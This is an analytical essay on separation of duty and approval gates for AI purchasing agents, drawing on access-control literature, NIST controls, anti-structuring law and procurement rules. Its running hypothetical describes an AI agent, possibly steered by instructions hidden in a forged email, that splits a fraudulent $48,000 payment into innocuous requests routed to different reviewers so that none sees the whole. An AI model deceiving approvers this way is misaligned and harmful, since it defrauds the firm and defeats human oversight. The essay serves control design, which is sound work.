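# Separation of Duty When an AI Agent Splits a Task Among Human Approvers

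## Separation of duty and approval gates

Separation of duty requires a minimum number of different people, usually two, to take part in a sensitive task so that no insider can complete it alone. The standard example is a clerk who both creates and approves purchase orders, and who can therefore invent an order, approve it and pocket the money. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, point out that if one person creates the orders and another approves them, at least two people must conspire to commit the same fraud.

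Firms now give work of this kind to AI agents, programs built on a language model that plan a task and carry it out step by step. The agent does what the clerk used to do, and people only approve. A firm can still require approval from two different employees, but the agent now prepares the requests. It decides how to split the task and, unless someone else makes that choice, whom to ask about each piece.

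### Users, roles and gates

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, distinguishes a user from a principal. A user is the individual who is accountable for an identifiable set of activities. A principal is whatever holds authorizations inside the computer system, in practice an account. One user can have several principals, so somebody with two logins could act as both people in a task that requires two. Simon and Zurko therefore want the software to group all of a person's principals together, so that it separates duties between users. An AI agent can hold authorizations and act under its own account, so it can be a principal, but it is not an individual whom the firm can hold accountable. An approval from a second agent would therefore add a principal without adding a person.

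A permission allows one form of access, such as reading a file rather than changing it. In a purchasing system, a permission might allow someone to create a supplier or release a payment. Organizations usually grant permissions through roles rather than one at a time. Simon and Zurko describe a role as linking a group of people to a group of actions and the targets, such as orders or supplier records, on which they may take those actions. An employee who joins the role gets all its permissions. A transaction is a set of steps that together complete one piece of business, such as paying a supplier.

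An approval gate holds a proposed action until the required people have approved it. A reviewer is a human who has to approve or refuse one proposed action. Saltzer and Schroeder described something close to a gate, the "prescript", which is a rule that a person must follow before getting access. They valued it for "introducing an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". A gate gives the reviewer time for that judgment, but how much judgment the reviewer can exercise in that time depends on what the request contains.

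### From two keys to many steps

The idea entered computer security in 1973, when the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham observed that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than one that opens with a single key. Saltzer and Schroeder made this one of their eight design principles and called it "separation of privilege". They reasoned that once the lock is shut, its owner can keep the keys apart and give each one to a different person, organization or program, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" can open it. Their examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the launch system for nuclear weapons, which needs the right command from each of two officers.

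In both examples, the two people authorize the same action. Each officer knows what the command does and approves the whole launch. Saltzer and Schroeder had no reason to dwell on this, but much of the protection depends on it.

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson wrote about the integrity of commercial data and proposed dividing an office process into steps, with a different person performing each one. According to Simon and Zurko, Clark and Wilson counted separation of duty as one of two major mechanisms against fraud and error, and wanted the data in the system to correspond to the real things it represents. A supplier record should correspond to an actual company, and an entry for goods received to goods on a shelf. The idea is roughly that people who do different steps deal with different parts of the world, so if one of them invents something, another will look for it and find nothing.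 Clark and Wilson also suggested picking the people at random, so that people planning a fraud could not count on working together.

Their scheme left enforcement to a security administrator, who had to keep the separations in mind while granting each user permission to run particular procedures on particular data. Simon and Zurko note that this work was difficult and done by hand, so administrators rarely repeated it and permissions stayed fixed. Nash and Poland studied a portable security device, used commercially, that was closer to a modern approval gate. It had two groups of authorizing officers with no members in common. Each day the firm chose one or two officers of the day from each group, and every transaction needed an authorization from each group. The device also separated the officers from the manager who chose them, although its documentation suggested that a small company might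 let the same people do both jobs.

Role-based access control, which researchers made more precise during the 1990s, let an administrator state a separation rule once, for roles, and leave the checking to software. Under static separation, for instance, someone who may act as Order Creator may never act as Order Approver. Dynamic separation limits what people do while the work is under way, and history-based separation limits what they may do based on what they have already done. Simon and Zurko wrote that the term had "no single accepted meaning", and a firm that claims to have separation of duty may have any of these forms.

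### One bad insider, and the cost of recruiting a second

The designers of every form of separation of duty had roughly the same threat in mind, a single insider who is dishonest or mistaken. A second person helps against mistakes by being unlikely to make the same one, or by noticing it. A second person helps against dishonesty because the insider then needs a conspirator. The designers did not claim that two people could never conspire, only that conspiring is dangerous for those who join, because, as Simon and Zurko put it, a conspiracy significantly raises "the risk of disclosure and capture".

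A little arithmetic makes this concrete. Suppose a dishonest employee must recruit $k$ colleagues, and each one reports the plan with probability $p$, independently of the others. The plan stays secret with probability

$$(1-p)^k.$$

If each recruit independently has a probability $p = 0.3$ of revealing the plot, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of secrecy is 70% with one recruit and about 4% with nine. Real colleagues do not act independently, and a careful plotter approaches the corruptible ones first, so the chance surely falls more slowly in practice. It still falls with each extra person, which is the reason to require more people.

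The calculation assumes that $p$ is the chance that someone reports a plan after hearing it. The dishonest employee has to reveal the plan to ask for help. An approver who hasn't heard the plan can't report it, and can stop the scheme only by noticing something wrong with the request itself. The chance of that may be much smaller than 0.3 or, for a well-made request, close to zero.

### Present requirements

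The main American catalogue of security controls is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. It contains the rule in two places. One is control AC-5, "Separation of Duties", which requires an organization to identify and document which duties of individuals need separating, then define access authorizations to support that separation. The stated aim is to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", so NIST concedes, as the older writers did, that the control may not stop people who conspire. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a searchable copy of the catalogue, marks AC-5 as part of the moderate and high baselines, which are the default sets of controls for more sensitive systems.

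Enhancement AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization", is closer to Needham's lock. The organization lists privileged commands or other actions that the system carries out only if two authorized individuals approve. NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the duty among people, again to make collusion harder, and to consider the risk of delay where public safety needs an immediate response. NIST published this revision of the catalogue in September 2020, and both texts are unchanged in its most recent listed release, dated August 27, 2025.

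AC-3(2) requires two people to approve each command, but nothing in its wording connects the pair who approve one command to the pair who approve the next. According to the discussion under AC-5, organizations should consider all of their systems together when they write the policy, because violations can span several systems. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't explain how anyone would detect such a violation while it is happening.

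Neither control mentions AI agents. NIST intends to fill that gap with overlays, which adapt the catalogue's controls to particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page updated on October 20, 2026, lists one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents. (A September 2026 executive order tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".) So far the project has posted a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but no overlay for agents.

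Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets a two-person rule, but only for remote biometric identification, such as software that recognizes a face in a camera feed. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated as at July 27, 2026, an organization that uses such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Recital 73 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from one organization or several, and one of them may be the person operating the system.

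This rule does not apply yet. The requirements for the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) and the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) both confirm the new date. Article 14(5) would not cover a purchasing agent anyway, but its wording is useful here because it requires more of the approvers than AC-3(2) does. They must check separately, and they must be competent to check. Like the two officers with the launch command, both approvers look at the same thing, in this case a single identification.

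### A fictitious supplier and ten reviewers

A hypothetical firm uses dual authorization more widely than either American control requires. An AI purchasing agent handles its suppliers, and ten employees serve as reviewers. Paying a new supplier takes five steps. The agent prepares each step, and the system carries it out only after two different reviewers have approved it.

| Step | What the agent proposes | What would have to be true |
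|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create the supplier | The company exists and the firm wants to buy from it |
| 2 | Enter bank details | The account belongs to that company |
| 3 | Raise the orders | Somebody at the firm needs the goods |
| 4 | Confirm receipt | The goods arrived |
| 5 | Release payment | All of the above |

As a further safeguard, any invoice of $10,000 or more also goes to the finance director. The software compares each invoice with that limit separately and does not add invoices up.

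Now suppose that the supplier is fictitious and the bank account belongs to whoever gains from the fraud. A single invoice for the full $48,000 would exceed the limit and go to the finance director, so the agent bills it as five invoices of $9,600, each $400 under the limit. The five orders go through step 3 together and the five payments go through step 5 together, so the scheme needs ten approvals, two at each of five steps. With ten reviewers available, the agent can send each request to someone who has seen none of the others.

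The agent in this example may have followed instructions that an outsider hid in a forged email, or it may have developed a goal of its own that money would help it achieve. The reviewers receive the same requests in either case.

Clark and Wilson had a different person *perform* each step, but here a single agent performs all five. So this firm may be less protected than it appears, even though ten people stand between the agent and the money and the crooked clerk faced at most one. The reviewer who approves step 4 may not have been near the loading dock and may have seen only a receipt form that the agent filled in. The agent also doesn't need to recruit anyone, because it can send each reviewer an ordinary-looking request, and no one who approves it joins a conspiracy or learns of one.

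If all ten approve, the firm's records will be in order, with two approvals at every step, ten different approvers, and no invoice over the limit. These records will show how many people agreed. When an agent proposes the steps and can send each one to a different reviewer, which forms of separation of duty also show that someone with the power to refuse saw enough to understand their combined effect?

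## How valid approvals of the parts can permit a harmful whole

The case for separation of duty is an argument about what a dishonest insider would have to do to get around it. It has four premises:

1. The harm needs several steps.
2. No small group can take all of the steps.
3. Each further person who takes a step must knowingly join the scheme.
4. Someone who knows about the scheme will often refuse to help, or report it.

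If all four are true, the insider has to tell several colleagues about the plan, and one of them will probably stop it. A firm can make the first two true by dividing its work into steps and restricting who may take them. The fourth is a fairly safe claim about people. The premise that each person must knowingly join usually goes unstated. Simon and Zurko, for instance, do not state it in their purchase-order example, though their conclusion depends on it.

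This is a reasonable shortcut for a human clerk. A clerk could try to fool the approver with a convincing fake order instead of recruiting them, but the approver read the whole order, probably dealt with the same clerk every week, and may have known whether anyone needed the goods. Fooling the approver repeatedly was risky, so a careful thief might well have preferred an accomplice.

An AI agent that prepares every request can more easily carry out a scheme without partners, which removes the third premise. The harm still needs several steps, and no small group approves them all, but the approvers no longer have to know about the scheme.

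### What counts as splitting

Splitting means dividing one task into requests that each look acceptable, so that no reviewer judges the whole. To put it more exactly, take a task made up of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ whose combined effect is $H$. An agent has split the task if

- carrying out all of the actions produces $H$,
- each action looks acceptable on the evidence in its own request, and
- no reviewer has to judge $H$, or sees enough of the actions to work it out.

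How much is "enough" depends on which combinations of actions do harm. The definition leaves out motive, so it also covers an agent that divides a task only because the purchasing software has a separate screen for each step.

The agent in the purchasing example splits the invoice by amount, which people did long before agents existed. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes a US veterans' hospital where supply purchases on a government card had a $3,000 limit. One cardholder bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900 and used the card again 22 minutes later.

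Splitting by item separates things that belong together. According to the Washington Examiner's *South Carolina Veterans Affairs employees misused government purchasing cards, IG finds*, staff divided a $5,483 order for lock-and-key sets into $2,800 of keys and $2,683 of locks, and placed the two orders with the same vendor seven minutes apart. A reviewer who saw only the key order would have had no reason to object.

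Splitting over time spreads requests out until they look routine. The inspector general's office of the US Department of Veterans Affairs found that staff in one regional network kept buying restroom supplies by card for years after the contract for them expired (VA OIG, 2017). Splitting by step divides a process into its stages, such as adding a supplier and later paying it. An agent can combine these forms. The agent in the purchasing example splits by amount and by step, and it could also split over time by sending one invoice a month.

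### Ten honest approvals

The agent in that example must complete all five steps to get money to the fictitious supplier, and nobody approves more than one of them. The reviewers who approve the new supplier see a company name, an address and a reason to buy from it. The firm has ordered nothing yet, so approval seems harmless. The reviewers of the bank details see an account for a supplier that two colleagues have already accepted.

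The next two reviewers see all five orders and could work out that they total $48,000. But enforcing the finance director's limit is not their job, and $48,000 is not an unusual amount to spend on goods that somebody needs. Whoever reviews the receipt sees a form that matches the orders. Whoever releases the money sees five invoices that match the orders and the receipt, from a supplier on the approved list. The documents agree because the agent prepared them all.

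By this point, the earlier approvals serve as evidence that the supplier is real. An approver who wonders about this can see that four colleagues approved the supplier's record and bank account, but those four saw only what the agent gave them. Any of the ten approvers might willingly report a fraud, but none of them knows of one, so their honesty does not prevent it.

The arithmetic changes accordingly. Let $q_i$ be the chance that reviewer $i$ refuses because of something in the request itself. If the reviewers decide independently, all $n$ of them approve with probability

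$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i).$$

Suppose a scheme needs approval from all ten reviewers, and each independently has a 30% chance of refusing. The scheme then succeeds less than 3% of the time. If splitting the task lowers each reviewer's chance of refusing to 1%, the scheme succeeds about 90% of the time. A single reviewer who saw the whole scheme and had a 30% chance of refusing would let it through 70% of the time, and so would protect the firm better than the ten who saw pieces. These percentages are only illustrative, and real refusal rates would have to be measured. Reviewers are also unlikely to decide independently if they trust each other's approvals.

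When the refusal probabilities $q_i$ are small, the chance that anyone refuses is roughly their sum. If a firm doubles the number of reviewers and each one, seeing half as much, becomes half as likely to refuse, the firm gains almost nothing. A human conspiracy gets riskier with each extra recruit, but this scheme may get less risky for the agent with each extra reviewer, provided that each sees less. If the firm responded by requiring ten different approvers, the agent would already meet that requirement.

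Splitting by amount also keeps the finance director out of the approval. It is unclear how much difference the director would have made, since a single $48,000 invoice with a matching order and receipt might have satisfied the director too. The limit would have helped only if the larger sum had prompted someone to check whether the company existed.

### Collusion, self-approval and altered actions

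The ten reviewers in the example are different people who know nothing of the fraud, and the system carries out exactly what they approved. The case therefore differs from collusion, in which at least two people knowingly help with the scheme. It also differs from self-approval, in which one person or program both makes the request and approves it, perhaps through a second account, and from cases where someone alters an action after approval, for instance by changing the account number just before payment.

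The distinction matters because the usual remedies differ. Requiring someone other than the requester to approve addresses self-approval, and software that compares the payment with the approved request can catch an altered account number, but neither would have stopped the five steps in the example. Rotating reviewers, which NIST recommends as a safeguard against collusion, might even help an agent that splits a task, because a reviewer who has rotated out does not see the later steps.

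### Cash deposits

Any limit that applies to one transaction at a time gives people a reason to split transactions, and US banking law has dealt with this for decades. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Someone with $48,000 who wanted to avoid a report could make five deposits of $9,600. This limit has the same weakness as the finance director's, although it triggers a report rather than requiring an approval, and the bank may still accept the deposit.

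One remedy is to add the deposits together. The federal regulation *Aggregation* (31 CFR 1010.313) requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000, either paid in or paid out, in one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's domestic branches count together, and deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday count toward the next business day. The customer's purpose makes no difference, so a shopkeeper who innocently deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon also triggers a report.

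The words "if it knows" matter because five tellers could each take one deposit without anyone connecting them. Under the parallel rule for casinos, as given in CustomsMobile's *Aggregation*, a casino is treated as knowing whatever any employee knows from their work, including from examining the casino's records. Section 1010.313 has no such provision for banks. Even at a casino, someone still has to look at the records, and an organization can have all the pieces in its files without any one person having put them together.

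It is also not always obvious whose transactions to add. BankersOnline's *CTR Required for Deposit In Business & Joint?* (2012), a question-and-answer page for bankers, describes a married couple who make two deposits on the same day: the wife puts $4,000 in their joint account, and the husband puts $7,000 in a business account. The deposits total $11,000, but according to the page, the bank need not add them if the business is a separate entity, because different people made them for different parties. After banks asked how to treat businesses with a common owner, FinCEN (2012), the Treasury bureau in charge of these reports, issued further guidance.

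Daily totals also leave a gap, since a person can deposit $9,600 on each of five days. A separate criminal statute, section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code (*Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*), forbids anyone to structure transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reports, or to help someone else do so. It sets no time period and applies across "one or more" institutions, so changing banks is no defense. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender also breaks another federal law or the offense is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

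The aggregation rule therefore requires no judgment about purpose, but it applies only within a day. The criminal statute has no such time limit, but someone must later prove the purpose. The rule for cash carried across the US border combines the two. According to the definitions reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1010*, the $10,000 total normally covers one calendar day, but it covers "one or more days" if the traveler is trying to evade the reporting requirement.

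The $10,000 figure was still in force in the eCFR text of August 13, 2026. It may rise, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the department was considering higher thresholds (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

### Split purchases

Public procurement is closer to the purchasing example. US agencies can make very small purchases, called micro-purchases, with few formalities. The ceiling for these purchases rose to $15,000 on October 1, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). George Mason University's *FAROut September 15, 2025* (2025) gives the previous ceiling as $10,000 and reports that the ceiling for a wider set of simplified procedures rose from $250,000 to $350,000 on the same day.

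The light scrutiny is deliberate. Under Part 12 of the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the federal purchasing rules, a buyer need not seek competing quotations for a micro-purchase if the price seems reasonable. The buyer has to verify the price only if it looks suspicious or the buyer does not understand the market. The council reasons that checking may cost more than it saves. That is sensible for one purchase of printer paper, but it lets anyone who can divide a large purchase into small ones escape most of the checks.

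Paragraph (c)(2) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *13.003 Policy* prohibits buyers from breaking a requirement that exceeds a threshold into several smaller purchases "merely to" use the simplified procedures or avoid the rules for larger purchases. A requirement is something the agency needs, so the rule groups purchases by need and sets no time period. The word "merely" means that the reason for the split matters. An office that buys paper in January and again in June because it ran out presumably has not broken the rule.

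The ban on splitting is being renumbered. In the rewritten text, it is at 12.001(d) for commercial products and services and, in Part 13 of the *FAR Overhaul*, at 13.001(c) for noncommercial ones. The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that virtually all agencies have adopted the rewritten text as an authorized departure from the old one. The FAR Council proposed these parts as regulations on September 18, 2026, but gave no date for the final version.

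| Rule | What counts together | Period | Whose transactions | Does purpose matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash aggregation, 31 CFR 1010.313 | Cash paid in, or cash paid out, at all domestic branches | One business day | Those by or for one person, if the bank knows | No |
| Structuring, 31 U.S.C. 5324 | Transactions that someone arranges to evade a report | None fixed | Anyone's, at one or more institutions | Yes |
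| Split purchases, FAR 13.003(c)(2) | Purchases that meet one requirement | None fixed | The purchasing agency's | Yes |

If the firm in the example copied the bank rule and added up each supplier's invoices for the day, the five invoices would total $48,000 and go to the finance director. The agent could avoid that by sending one invoice a day or by inventing five suppliers. Grouping purchases by need, as in procurement, would in principle catch both. But someone would have to decide which purchases meet the same need, and in this firm the agent writes the description of what each order is for.

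A cumulative limit caps the total effect of many actions, in addition to any limit on each one. It would at least not depend on purpose. Federal buyers already have something similar in the blanket purchase agreement, a sort of charge account with a supplier. Under Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul*, such an agreement must limit the size of each purchase and may also cap the total over a stated period.

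Bans on splitting have not made it rare. VA OIG audited purchase cards at the veterans' health care system in St. Louis and found 178 split purchases worth about $425,000, an average of roughly $2,400 each. Another 57 purchases, worth about $139,000, exceeded the micro-purchase limit without being part of a split. Employees had followed instructions from their accounting department that conflicted with the federal rules, so much of this was probably not deliberate evasion. VA OIG recommended training and a rigorous monitoring system to identify and prevent improper purchases.

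Auditors tend to find splits by comparing records across purchases. In a wider review of the same department, described in another item in FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, auditors matched card records on details such as the date and the merchant. They flagged some 226,000 potential split purchases worth more than $560 million, though two similar purchases on one day may be proper. An agent that varied the date and the merchant would have produced fewer matches. In April 2026, the Municipality of Anchorage's *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* (2026) also reported several transactions that cardholders had split to get around their limits.

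### The agent still cannot act alone

The firm's approval gates still offer some protection. The agent cannot pay anyone on its own, because it needs approval from ten people, and any of them can stop it by refusing. An agent that openly requested $48,000 for a stranger's bank account would have to get past a human reader. An agent that splits the request must still make each part plausible, and it leaves a record that an investigator can use later.

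But the scheme also needs a bank to transfer the money, and nobody would count the bank as a second check on the purchase. A reviewer's power to refuse protects the firm only if the reviewer has a reason to use it, and the agent has left that reason out of the request. Simon and Zurko say that separation of duty is meant to spread both responsibility and authority over several people. In the example, the firm has made each reviewer responsible for only a form, so nobody is responsible for the decision to pay this company $48,000.

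The objection is stronger when approving a step requires a reviewer to examine something the agent did not prepare. If only warehouse staff can confirm receipts, and they count the boxes to do it, they will probably catch the fictitious goods. Because the protection comes from the counting, one person who counts may protect the firm better than several who read the form.

### A good reviewer would ask

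A more serious objection is that competent reviewers look beyond the documents they are given. Before releasing the money, a good reviewer might ask who ordered the goods, whether they arrived and how the firm found this supplier. One phone call to a number from an independent directory could end the scheme. Splitting the task works only when reviewers ask no such questions or accept poor answers.

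Unfortunately, the easiest way to get an answer is to ask the agent or look in the records it prepared. A reviewer who asks whether the goods arrived will find a receipt with two approvals on it. The reviewer also needs a reason to investigate this request rather than the others that day, but a genuine new supplier would have produced the same forms. Telephoning every supplier before every approval would catch more fraud but use up much of the time the firm hoped to save by using an agent.

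Experience with purchase cards suggests that firms should not count on approvers to ask questions. In the restroom supplies case, VA OIG found that approving officials did not question what looked like the same routine purchases recurring every year. The auditors called the oversight ineffective and, according to VA OIG's summary, questioned $73,000 of costs. Those officials could see a pattern that ten reviewers of separate steps would not have seen. At the hospital that bought the bed cables, investigators also blamed approving officials for not monitoring cardholders adequately, according to FEDweek.

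These audits cannot show how often reviewers question purchases, because when an official's question stops an improper purchase, there is none for an auditor to find. The restroom supplies were also ordinary goods, and an official could reasonably have seen nothing alarming in them. An agent that splits a fraud well would try to make each request look just as ordinary.

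## Static separation: no one person holds every permission

An organization that cannot count on its approvers to ask questions can still limit what each of them can do. Static separation does this by restricting which permissions one person may hold. The organization checks the restriction before any work begins, so its software does not need to track who did what.

The exact definition comes from Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*. List the permissions that a sensitive task needs, $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and choose a number $k$, the fewest people who should be able to complete the task between them. The number must be at least 2 and at most $n$. They write the policy as

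$$\mathrm{ssod}\langle\{p_1,\dots,p_n\},\,k\rangle,$$

and it holds when no $k-1$ users together have all $n$ permissions. If $\mathrm{perms}(u)$ is the set of permissions that user $u$ holds, then for every choice of users $u_1,\dots,u_{k-1}$,

$$\{p_1,\dots,p_n\}\not\subseteq\bigcup_{i=1}^{k-1}\mathrm{perms}(u_i).$$

With $k=2$, this is the familiar rule that nobody can do the whole task alone. Kuhn's *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* had already used that rule as a safety condition. A larger $k$ also prevents small groups from completing the task. The policy concerns what people could do, so a firm violates it as soon as two employees could together complete a task that should require three, even if neither has done anything wrong.

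### Four permissions and three people

Li and colleagues illustrate the definition with a purchase in four steps, which they take from Clark and Wilson. Somebody orders the goods, somebody records the invoice and checks it against the order, somebody confirms that the goods arrived, and somebody authorizes payment. Each step has its own permission. The firm wants the whole task to need at least three people, and it wants nobody to be able both to order and to pay:

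$$\mathrm{ssod}\langle\{\text{order},\text{invoice},\text{goods},\text{payment}\},3\rangle,\qquad \mathrm{ssod}\langle\{\text{order},\text{payment}\},2\rangle.$$

The first column of the table gives their assignment of permissions to three employees. The other two columns are attempts to repair it.

| | Original | Payment moves to Carl | Carl also gives up ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | goods, payment | goods | goods |
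| Bob | order, invoice | order, invoice | order, invoice |
| Carl | order | order, payment | payment |
| Does the whole task need three people? | No, Alice and Bob are enough | Yes | Yes |
| Is everyone unable both to order and to pay? | Yes | No, Carl can do both | Yes |

In the original assignment, no employee's permissions look dangerous on their own, and the problem appears only when Alice's and Bob's are combined. Moving one permission satisfies the policy that this combination violates, but the new assignment violates the other policy.

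### Exclusive roles

Organizations usually enforce static separation through roles. Two roles are mutually exclusive if nobody may belong to both. In the general form that Li and colleagues use, a constraint consists of $m$ roles and a number $t$, and no user may belong to $t$ or more of those roles.

In their purchasing example, the Warehouse role can confirm goods, Accounting can record invoices, Finance can authorize payment, and both Engineering and Quality can place orders. Three constraints enforce the two policies. The first bars anyone from holding more than one of Warehouse, Accounting and Finance, so confirming goods, recording invoices and authorizing payment require three different people. The second bars anyone in Engineering from joining Finance, and the third does the same for Quality, so nobody can both place orders and authorize payment.

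If the administrator forgets the constraint on Quality, an employee who belongs to both Quality and Finance can order goods and pay for them without breaking any remaining constraint. Exclusive roles are therefore a mechanism for achieving the policy, and whether they achieve it depends on which permissions each role contains. If one role contained all four permissions, making roles exclusive would not help.

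A static separation policy is easy to confuse with the role constraints meant to enforce it, because the American standard for role-based access control calls those constraints "static separation of duty." Purdue University's lecture slides *Constraints in Role Based Access Control* give a practical reason to distinguish them. If an administrator makes two roles exclusive and later changes their permissions, the exclusion may no longer enforce the policy.

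Kuhn found a sufficient condition for safety when $k=2$. The organization divides the task's permissions among exclusive roles, and no permission in an exclusive role may appear in any other role. In the example, Engineering and Quality could no longer both have the order permission. Kuhn also showed that a weaker condition, under which each exclusive role has some permission that the other lacks, is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

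Role constraints can also be stricter than the policy. If Alice confirms goods and records invoices, Bob orders and Carl pays, the task still needs three people, but Alice breaks the rule against holding both the Warehouse and Accounting roles. Li and colleagues prove that when a policy requires at least $k$ people to cover $n$ roles, and $k$ is strictly between 2 and $n$, any set of exclusions strong enough to enforce the policy also forbids some safe assignments.

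### How hard it is to check

Li and colleagues worked out how much computation three different checks require.

| Check | Difficulty | When the organization needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Do people's current permissions satisfy the policy? | coNP-complete | When anyone gains a permission |
| Do people's current roles respect the exclusions? | Efficient | When anyone joins a role |
| Do the exclusions guarantee the policy, whoever joins which role? | coNP-complete | When the contents of a role change |

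A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has evidence that a computer can verify quickly. For the first check, the evidence is a group of fewer than $k$ people whose permissions cover the task. Such a group is easy to verify but may be hard to find. A coNP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and most computer scientists believe that no method solves all such problems quickly.

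*The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016) explains informally that checking the policy is difficult because the checker has to consider every group of users smaller than the required number. Li and colleagues prove the difficulty using set cover, a well-known puzzle that asks whether some fixed number of sets, chosen from a larger collection, can together contain every item on a list. Here the items are permissions, and each set contains the permissions that one user holds. The policy fails exactly when $k-1$ of these sets cover the list.

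Checking the exclusions is much easier because the software can count roles one person at a time. But somebody must also verify that the exclusions enforce the policy, and this is coNP-complete even in the simplest case, where each exclusion concerns two roles and $k$ is 2. Li and colleagues call this result "quite surprising", since people had used exclusive roles for years assuming that they did enforce it.

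These results describe the worst case as organizations and policies grow, and they should not be a problem for a firm of ordinary size. A firm with ten employees and a policy with $k=3$ has to check only 45 pairs. Li and colleagues mention a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. At that bank, $k=3$ would require checking some 800 million pairs, which a computer can do, and $k=4$ would require checking almost 11 trillion groups of three.

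Even with 40,000 users, the bank can use a faster method if its policy involves few permissions. *A Multivariate Approach for Checking Resiliency in Access Control* (Crampton, Gutin and Watrigant, 2016) studies roughly the opposite problem, whether enough people remain to complete a task when some are absent. In its simplest form, this problem is also set cover, and the paper gives a method whose running time grows exponentially only with the number of permissions. This is possible because with four permissions, for example, there are only 16 combinations a person can hold, so for this purpose the bank's users fall into at most 16 groups.

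Verifying a set of exclusions is also manageable in practice. Li and colleagues translate the check into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that good software exists for. Its difficulty depends on the number of roles rather than the number of users. An organization needs to repeat the check only when the contents of roles change, which happens less often than people changing jobs. A small firm can check the policy directly every time.

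### Bob changes jobs

A firm can pass this check every day and still let one person do the whole task. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob has permission to order goods and places an order. An administrator then takes that permission away and gives him permission to authorize payments, so he can authorize payment for his own order.

Bob never held both permissions at once, so a check at any moment would have found nothing wrong. The last column of the table above has the same weakness. Removing Carl's order permission makes the assignment pass that check, but if Carl placed an order the week before, he can now pay for it.

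The policy describes which permissions people hold at a given moment, but a purchase takes time. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, recalls a related distinction from classical work on computer protection, between the rights people have now and the rights they could acquire through permitted changes. Bob's case is a little worse than the second. Even someone who worked out every future set of permissions might never find one in which Bob holds both, because the problem lies in the unfinished order he left behind.

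Li and colleagues suggest that before taking a permission from someone, the organization should clear the unfinished tasks that involve that permission or keep a history for them. In the earlier conference version of the paper, Li, Bizri and Tripunitara (2004) instead suggested that nobody be given a new permission while taking part in an unfinished task. Any of these remedies would stop Bob. But they all require the organization to keep track of who is involved in which unfinished task, and static separation was attractive partly because it didn't require this.

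An AI agent that handled access requests could exploit the gap deliberately. Parisel points out that an agent may be able to approve someone else's access to sensitive data that it cannot access itself. An agent with similar authority over roles could arrange Bob's transfer itself. The purchasing agent in the running example has no such authority, and from here on everyone's permissions stay fixed throughout the purchase.

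### An agent that can propose but not approve

Static separation constrains an agent quite well when permissions are fixed, provided the firm treats the agent as a separate user and gives it few permissions. The cloud provider AWS recommends that an agent have a service identity distinct from any human's, hold only the permissions its tasks need, and never inherit a person's permissions.

Some software for running agents has similar separations built in. In the system described in *L3M* (2026), an agent can grant permissions to agents it creates but never to itself. Developers can also set up one agent to build a program that only another agent can run, and the second cannot change what the first built. Kuhn's analysis of ordinary roles also implies that once any two roles are mutually exclusive, no role can include all the others. An administrator therefore could not give the agent a "superuser"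 role that combined proposing with approving.

The firm in the running example has ten reviewers, and any two of them can approve any step, so the agent and the same two reviewers could complete all five steps. The firm could impose the strictest separation the definition allows by dividing each gate into a first and a second approval and giving each reviewer exactly one of the ten resulting approval permissions. The agent would hold only the permission to propose.

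Let $P$ be the set of all 11 permissions. Each user holds just one, so the firm satisfies $\mathrm{ssod}\langle P, 11\rangle$. No stricter policy exists for this task, because $k$ cannot exceed the number of permissions. If $A$ is the set of users who take part in a completed purchase, the proof that the agent needs all ten reviewers is short:

1. The purchase uses every permission in $P$, so $P\subseteq\bigcup_{u\in A}\mathrm{perms}(u)$.
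2. Ten or fewer users cannot satisfy line 1 without violating the policy, so $A$ has at least 11 members, and at least ten of them are people.

The last step counts the agent as one user, however many accounts it has. The guarantee is then worth having because the agent cannot pay anyone, even with a corrupt reviewer's help. An outsider who took control of the agent and stole two reviewers' passwords would still need eight more approvals.

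### What the ten reviewers knew

The proof uses only one fact about each reviewer, $\mathrm{perms}(u)$, the set of permissions the reviewer holds, so it does not depend on what those ten people knew. Li and colleagues say explicitly that they treat permissions as opaque, meaning that they do not examine what is inside them. A reviewer who spends a morning investigating a supplier and one who glances at a form use the same permission, and the proof is equally valid for both. The argument for separation of duty also assumed that each participant would join a scheme knowingly, and a policy with no term for knowledge cannot establish this.

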